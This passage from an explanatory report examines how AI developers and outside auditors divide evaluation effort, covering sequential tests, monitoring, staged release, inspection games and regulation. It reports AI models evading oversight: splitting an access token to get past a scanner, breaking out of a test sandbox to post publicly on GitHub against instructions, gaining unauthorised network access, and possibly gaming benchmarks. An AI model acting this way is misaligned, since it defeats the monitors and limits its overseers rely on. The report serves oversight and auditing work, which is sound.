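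Comparisons between models have the same problem. If two models are equally good and an evaluator checks for a difference at ten evenly spaced points during testing, with a 5% false-alarm rate at each check, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p₁ a lower rate that the developer hopes the model achieves. The developer starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after every test:

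- after a pass, by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)
- after a failure, by p₁/p₀

The developer approves the model if the score ever reaches 20. If the true failure rate is exactly p₀, the score's expected value after the next test equals its current value. A score with this property that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer checks it. The same limit holds if the true rate is above p₀.

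With a failure-rate limit of 0.1% and a hoped-for rate of 0.01%, each pass multiplies the score by about 1.0009 and each failure divides it by ten. A model with no failures reaches 20 after about 3,330 tests, compared with 2,995 for a fixed-length test. Each failure adds about 2,560 tests, but the model can still pass, whereas a single failure is enough to fail the fixed-length test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.01% would fail the fixed-length test 26% of the time, but would eventually pass the sequential test, after about 4,500 tests on average. Repeating the calculation for every possible limit gives an upper bound on the failure rate that stays valid at every check, known as a confidence sequence.

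The developer must keep every result in the score. If it changes the model and restarts the score at 1, the new version has its own 5% chance of wrongful approval. To keep the total at 5%, the developer could allow 2.5% for the first version, 1.25% for the second, and so on, by raising the required score to 40 and then 80.

Kher and colleagues note that their Bayesian estimates also stay valid when earlier results determine the next test, unlike some methods that assume a fixed number of tests. The estimates are valid in the sense that they correctly combine the starting beliefs with the data, but this doesn't control how often a developer wrongly approves a model. With a typical starting belief, a developer who checked for long enough would eventually reach "95% sure" for a model exactly at the limit.

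### How many tasks a comparison needs

A sequential test may run out of budget without reaching an answer. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) measured how often this happens when evaluators compare two agents on part of a benchmark. Huang took public records in which every agent had finished the whole benchmark, revealed the tasks in random orders, and checked whether a partial run led to the same conclusion as the full one, led to a different conclusion, or left the comparison unresolved.

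A share of the tasks counted as enough if the partial run met three conditions. It could reach the wrong conclusion in at most 5% of cases in each direction. It could reach a conclusion before covering every group of tasks roughly in proportion to the group's size at most 5% of the time. It could leave at most 25% of comparisons unresolved. The table shows the share needed to decide which agent was better by any margin, or by more than 10 percentage points.

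| Benchmark | Better by any margin | Better by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps) | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 25% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | more than 95% | 35% |

Comparing two agents on a quarter of the SWE-bench Verified tasks rarely gave a wrong answer, but mostly because it left 94% of comparisons unresolved. Reporting only the error rate would have made the short run look reliable. Ranking two agents therefore took far more of this benchmark than scoring one, which Asgari and colleagues did accurately for about a fifth of the full cost.

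Running the cheapest tasks first worked badly. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost 11.5% as much as the full set, but never covered the required mix of airline, retail and telecom tasks. Running only that quarter missed four of the five cases in which one agent was better by more than 5 points. Those five cases come from only four agents, so the exact miss rate is unreliable.

Huang tested fixed stopping points on completed records, so the percentages don't carry over to new tasks or to an evaluator who stops when the results look clear. Developers can still adopt the method's basic precautions by setting the smallest difference that matters before testing, along with a minimum amount of testing in every context and the option to report a result as "unresolved".

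### Old failures and new contexts

Any update to a model can undo an earlier fix, so a decision to stop testing holds only until the next version. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needs tests it can repeat frequently.

Strictly, tests of the old version don't count towards a bound on the new one. In the running example, the four contexts together need 12,000 tests for a 0.1% limit, so repeating them for monthly updates would take 144,000 tests a year. Most developers will have to test this thoroughly only for major updates and the most dangerous contexts, and run fewer tests for the rest.

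*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that teams collect tasks from their own work and replay them for every release, running each task several times. It favors a small, varied set of tasks over many near-duplicates. The paper did not test whether this practice makes releases more reliable, but there is a statistical reason to repeat runs. If a fault appears in 10% of replies to a prompt, a single run after an ineffective fix will still pass 90% of the time. It takes 29 runs to bring the chance that they all pass below 5%.

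A rule that every run must pass can become too strict. Suppose a developer keeps 200 tasks and runs each five times on a model that passes 99% of runs. About ten tasks will fail at least once, and there is almost no chance that all 1,000 runs will pass. The developer could instead block a release only if the new model does clearly worse than the previous version.

Reusing old prompts makes that comparison more precise. If two versions each answer n prompts, a fraction k of the prompts are the same, and results on the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured change is

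(2σ²/n) × (1 − kρ)

With a correlation of 0.6, reusing every prompt cuts the variance by 60%, and reusing half cuts it by 30%. The other half can come from recent conversations, including contexts that clustering has newly found. Survey organisations make a similar compromise when they replace part of a panel in each round. A developer that never replaced its prompts would measure change precisely on an increasingly outdated set of uses, and might also train the model to pass those particular prompts.

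The developer can use its records to help decide how much to explore. Suppose that over the last few updates, 2,000 retests exposed 20 broken behaviours and 2,000 exploratory tests exposed five new faults. Retesting found four times as many problems, but if each new fault would have done ten times as much harm as a broken behaviour, exploration prevented 2.5 times as much harm per test and should get more of the next budget. This assumes that the next update resembles the last few. An update that adds a new tool or product needs more exploration because no old test covers the addition.

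### What monitoring can replace

After release, a developer can monitor real use with automatic graders, user reports and human review. Monitoring covers far more conversations than any test and doesn't need to imitate users. Its main drawback is that it usually finds a failure after somebody has suffered from it.

Suppose monitoring catches a fraction d of the failures that a fault causes. On average, the fault will cause 1/d failures before the developer notices one. It will then cause F more while the developer investigates and repairs it. If each failure does lasting harm L, after any refund or correction, the expected harm from leaving the fault to monitoring is

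chance that the fault exists × L × (1/d + F)

For example, suppose each context below gets a million uses a week and has a 10% chance of containing a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses. Repairs take a week, so F is 100. Running 30,000 tests before release would have a 95% chance of exposing the fault if it existed, and would cost $3,000 at ten cents per test.

| Failure | Lasting loss per failure | Failures that monitoring catches | Expected loss if left to monitoring |
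|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong spreadsheet formula | $2 | 1 in 10 | $22 |
| Payment to the wrong account, usually recovered | $20 | 1 in 2 | $204 |
| Wrong legal deadline, often reported | $80 | 1 in 2 | $816 |
| Wrong legal deadline, rarely reported | $80 | 1 in 1,000 | $8,800 |
| Payment to the wrong account, never recovered | $2,000 | 1 in 2 | $20,400 |

Only the last two are worth $3,000 of testing. The unrecoverable payment is the more obvious choice. The legal deadline error causes only a modest loss each time, but if tenants rarely connect a lost case with a chatbot's answer, it will cause about 1,000 failures before the developer hears of one. The same reasoning applies to losses that can't be measured in money, such as a death, but with a severity score.

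Testing agents costs more. At the $3.76 per task that Artificial Analysis reported for Fable 5.1, 30,000 tests would cost about $113,000, far more than the expected loss. The developer would do better to limit the damage, for instance by capping payments or asking users to confirm each one.

Some failures leave almost no trace for monitoring to find. Users may give a thumbs-up to a conversation that could disempower them, and tenants can't report a model's mistake in a landlord's letter if they don't know that a model wrote it. Contexts like these need testing before release even when each failure is fairly mild. Contexts where even one failure would be unacceptably severe also need it, because monitoring detects failures only after they happen.

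Agents can also get around the systems that watch them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its access token, the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces while its code was running. Each step could look acceptable to a monitor that checked one action at a time. OpenAI's newer monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, which prevents some harm instead of only recording it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

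A developer that tests dangerous agents has to pay for monitoring even before release, because the tests themselves need it. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

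### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model to a small group before testing everything, monitor it for failures, and expand access later. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, monitoring catches one failure in ten, and a repair takes a week, the developer will detect the fault after about 100,000 conversations on average and fix it a week later.

| | Release to 1% of users | Release to everyone |
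|---|---|---|
| Conversations per week | 1 million | 100 million |
| Average number of failures before the first one caught | 10 | 10 |
| Average time until then | 17 hours | 10 minutes |
| Further failures during the repair | 100 | 10,000 |

Releasing a model in stages saves users from most of the failures that would happen after the developer notices a fault, but it doesn't change how many happen before then. A developer that could withdraw the model within minutes would gain much less from a small first stage, except for faults that do immediate, irreversible damage or that spread when attackers copy one another.

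A deployment stage with no alerts is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it looks, because monitoring can miss failures. If n conversations produce no alerts and monitoring catches a fraction d of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(n × d). A million conversations without an alert would rule out rates above three per million if monitoring caught every failure, but only rates above 30 per million if it caught one in ten. The developer can estimate d by running known failures through the monitor.

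OpenAI reports that limited, monitored use of its long-running model by employees revealed behavior that its tests before release had missed. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated test environment and then posted them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, improved the model and its monitoring, and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

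OpenAI also found that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It published no rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. But the sequence is a good reason to hold back part of the budget, because a developer that uses all 10,000 tests before release has none left for the failures that its first users find.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages, which are research, staff use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

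| Stage | What OpenAI checks |
|---|---|
| Research | Whether teams of models can escape their isolated environments or reach the internet |
| Before use by staff | Whether the model behaves as intended, and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
| Before public release | Further safety tests, alerts from staff use, and outside tests of the most capable models |

The order puts containment questions first, when a failure would matter even without users, and leaves some questions until staff use has supplied evidence. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge during development. Reviews also take time, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed longer to meet its safety standards.

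A developer learns little about some contexts from staff use. Employees are adults, usually know how the model works, and mostly use it for their jobs. A month without alerts from them is useful evidence about coding agents but almost no evidence about teenagers or people in acute distress. A two-week stage also can't reveal harms that develop slowly in someone who talks to the model every day for months. For these contexts, the developer needs targeted tests before release and a later stage that includes the relevant users and lasts long enough for slow harms to appear.

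Staging also requires the ability to stop. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor most of the copies or take them back, so it has to test the model before publishing them.

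## How developers and outside auditors divide their effort

Developers don't publish a breakdown of their evaluation budgets. They describe tests and results in the system card released with a model, but seldom state how many queries, expert hours or weeks they spent on each context. Outsiders have to infer the split from what the developers chose to report.

### What developers report

Companies test dangerous capabilities and ordinary behaviour under different conditions. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs its safety tests, including those on disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings because these account for the vast majority of use. It tests capabilities at the highest setting to find their upper limit. This is a sensible way to reduce the number of tests, but the safety results provide little evidence about how the model behaves for users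 who choose longer reasoning. The same update included OpenAI's first dedicated tests for users under 18, almost four years after it released ChatGPT.

Developers also publish long documents about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long and covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. At least 67 of the pages are about misalignment. The part on whether safeguards would contain a misaligned model has about one page on use by customers and about nine on everything else, mostly use inside Anthropic. The company considers catastrophic harm from outside use less likely. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also concentrates on severe risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

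Page counts show which risks a company feels it has to justify in public, but they are a poor measure of testing, since an argument about biological weapons may need many pages and few experiments. A bad reply to a person in acute distress falls outside all of Anthropic's three categories of catastrophic threat, so any evidence about that context has to come from the system card.

Some companies have disclosed more about who does the testing. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. They worked in four phases from March to June, using an internal tool for the first three and the full iPhone app for the last. If each person had tested in one language, there would have been an average of just over two testers per language, which is enough to notice an obvious problem but too few to measure a failure rate.

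### What published evaluations cover

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored each on seven topics from 0 to 3, where 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 a detailed account. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

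The table gives the developers' average scores on the four topics that concern what a model does, and their average across all seven topics. The other three are environmental costs, financial costs and the working conditions of content moderators.

| Topic | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.29 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
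| Differences in performance between groups | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.47 |
| All seven topics | 0.51 | 1.30 | 0.74 |

All three companies reported less about differences between groups than about sensitive content. An evaluator who wanted to know whether a model fails Swahili speakers more often than English speakers would usually have learned little from a release report. In interviews, developers linked the focus on toxic content with the damage such content can do to a company's reputation. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

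These scores measure reporting, so a company that tested privacy thoroughly but published nothing would get a zero. The gap between developers and outsiders is also probably smaller than it looks. Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for each topic, and a paper about bias will naturally describe its bias tests in more detail than a release report that has to cover every topic. The study also left out joint evaluations with METR, Apollo Research (a firm that tests models for scheming) and AISI, because these concern other risks, such as biological weapons. It therefore can't show how developers divide their effort between catastrophic risks and ordinary use.

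Outside auditors also fill the gaps unevenly. They mostly test American models, followed by Chinese ones, probably because these are the most popular. This resembles dividing effort among models in proportion to their use, which has the same weakness as dividing it that way among contexts. A less popular model gets little outside scrutiny, however badly it behaves. Outsiders can't help at all on some topics, such as the working conditions of data workers and content moderators. Only 8% of release reports mentioned these conditions, and nobody outside the company has the records.

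### How red teams choose their targets

Feffer, Sinha and their colleagues surveyed the field in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) and found that people used "red teaming" for exercises with very different scopes and structures. They thought red teaming was valuable but warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

The interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues help explain how evaluations come to omit some contexts and users. Ten of the 22 practitioners reused existing sets of harmful prompts along with the original authors' list of harms, which in effect determined how the new evaluators divided their budgets. One practitioner mostly chose requests for illegal advice, which he considered "most important and most straightforward", over fake news about celebrities. Another examined a data set with more than 100 labelled harmful actions and found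 that most were rewordings of the same few. An evaluator who divided a budget evenly among those labels could therefore spend most of it on a few harms.

Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages. Such tests would miss the harms that Sharma and colleagues saw build up over long conversations. None of the 22 had red-teamed with experts from outside computer science, although one said that it takes a professional to judge whether instructions for making poison gas would work.

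Fifteen of the practitioners were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are weak evidence about how large companies spend their budgets. They are better evidence about the public data sets that evaluators without large budgets rely on.

Microsoft's red team starts from the product instead of a list of prompts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains that the team imitates real attacks on complete systems because tests of a model alone miss weaknesses in the software around it. For each operation, the team describes the system, the person being imitated, that person's methods, the weakness and the resulting harm. The person can be an attacker or an ordinary user, and in one case study the team examined how a chatbot responds to someone in distress. Describing the user and the product before writing prompts helps the team keep both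 in mind. Because the paper consists of lessons and case studies, another company can copy the team's method but not how it divided its effort.

### Why auditors should be hard to predict

An outside auditor has a harder problem than a developer. It usually lacks logs of real use. It can replay public conversations from datasets such as WildChat, but the resulting estimates are rough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have also often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

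The developer can also prepare for tests it expects. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether their training just taught the models to game them. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a developer that knows an auditor will check health advice has a good reason to fix health advice first.

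Game theorists study this kind of problem with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who would save money by doing less than they should. Suppose the developer cares only about money, and the auditor can afford to thoroughly audit only one context, either health advice or conversations with people in acute distress, because each needs its own specialists. Repairing the model properly costs the developer $200,000 for health and $300,000 for distress. If the auditor finds that the developer has neglected a context, the release is delayed, which costs the developer $1 million.

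| Auditor's plan | Expected penalty for neglecting health | Expected penalty for neglecting distress | What the developer neglects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always audit health | $1,000,000 | $0 | Distress |
| Always audit distress | $0 | $1,000,000 | Health |
| Audit health with probability 30%, distress with 70% | $300,000 | $700,000 | Neither |

If an auditor checks one of two contexts and the developer can predict which, the audit protects only that context. Choosing the context at random protects both for the same budget, because the developer then expects to lose more by neglecting either context than by fixing it. The auditor can publish the probabilities in advance, as long as nobody learns which context was chosen until the developer has finished its work.

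In general, an audit deters neglect of a context if

chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects neglect × penalty ≥ cost of the repair

If the audit always detects neglect, the auditor must choose health with a probability of at least 20% and distress with a probability of at least 30%. The auditor can divide the remaining 50% between contexts, and the plan in the table gives most of it to distress, where failures do more harm. If the audit detected neglect only half the time, the required probabilities would double to 40% and 60%, leaving none to assign freely. If it always detected neglect but the penalty fell to $400,000, they would be 50% and 75%, which add up to more than 100%, so a single audit could no longer protect both contexts.

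An auditor who can test both contexts adequately should do so. If splitting the effort would make both audits too weak to find anything, it helps to pick one context at random. Prompts within a context should also be unpredictable, since a developer that knows them can train the model to answer them. Even with secret prompts, a model may recognise that it is being tested. The size of the penalty matters as much as the audit probabilities. Many outside evaluators can't delay a release, so the developer's expected loss from a critical report has to exceed the cost of the repair.

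### Checking large items and sampling the rest

Financial auditors have long examined the largest items individually and sampled the rest at random. One method, monetary-unit sampling, does both by selecting dollars instead of invoices. Suppose a company's invoices total $10 million and the auditor makes 100 selections, one every $100,000 from a random starting point. An invoice of $100,000 or more is certain to be chosen, while one of $5,000 has a 5% chance. International Standard on Auditing 240, which deals with fraud, also requires auditors to make their choice of procedures partly unpredictable.

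An auditor of a model could sample contexts in proportion to expected harm, just as financial auditors can sample by dollar value. With 50 selections spaced evenly along the running total of expected harm across 3,000 contexts, the auditor would always test any context with at least 2% of the total. A context with 0.1% would have a 5% chance of being tested. Most small contexts would go untested in any one year, but the developer couldn't know which ones it could safely neglect.

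The analogy is limited because an invoice has a stated amount, whereas expected harm depends on guessed failure rates and disputed severity scores. A developer that supplies those guesses can make a context less likely to be selected by describing it as safe. The auditor should therefore choose some contexts with equal probability, whatever their estimated harm.

Sampling from a ledger also can't find a debt that nobody recorded, so financial auditors have to check separately that the ledger is complete. AI developers have the same problem with their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents.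 In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found more transcripts with internet access that the first scan had not included, and these contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and ran it in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

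This two-stage method makes such a large search practical, but it depends on the first stage flagging the right transcripts. An auditor could check the first stage by reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts it didn't flag. If a sample of 3,000 contained no unauthorised access, the upper bound on the share of unflagged transcripts that did would be 0.1%, which could still be 472,000 transcripts.

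### What outside assessors can see

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest an outside auditor has had so far. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

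METR's earlier reviews show why access to the underlying data matters for an auditor. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it found the report's own evidence inadequate and relied mainly on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Part of the report's evidence was a staff survey with a small sample, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that a reader who saw only the summary could not have noticed.

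The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the misalignment part of the August report. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

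With deeper access, METR could examine more but couldn't publish all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to list what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where they have to take its word. METR used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

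OpenAI has instead given several organisations narrower tasks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scopes OpenAI set for Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further details.

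| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and OpenAI's monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
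| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the scopes are very narrow, only two assessors seem allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell an auditor what it is missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, assessors can ask to speak to more people, and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

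Agreeing on a scope also lets the developer know what the auditor will examine, which is a weakness in an inspection game. The METR arrangement partly avoids this because OpenAI knows which training run METR will examine but not which parts, and because records of past training are harder to alter than a model awaiting release. Transluce can request more access, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how any refusals affected its conclusions.

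OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. That focus is reasonable because some of the worst failures could occur before release. But none of the four scopes covers how ChatGPT treats a teenager or a person in crisis. The auditors with the best access aren't assigned to evaluate these contexts, which affect far more people.

Auditors can set their scope by starting from the developer's claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that auditors try to verify or falsify a company's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. That would direct effort to the evidence on which a release decision depends. Cotra cautions that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could clearly prove wrong. A claims-based audit also leaves out whatever the company makes no claim about. For example,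 auditors wouldn't have to check whether a model is safe for children if the developer never said it was.

### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier models concentrate on severe risks too. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. They must normally use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

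California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must explain how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gave dangerous replies to 1,000 suicidal people in separate conversations would probably not meet that definition, although the total harm could be far greater.

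New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

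None of these laws sets a minimum number of tests for any use case, language or group of users. If the Illinois auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, the company will still decide which contexts get tested.
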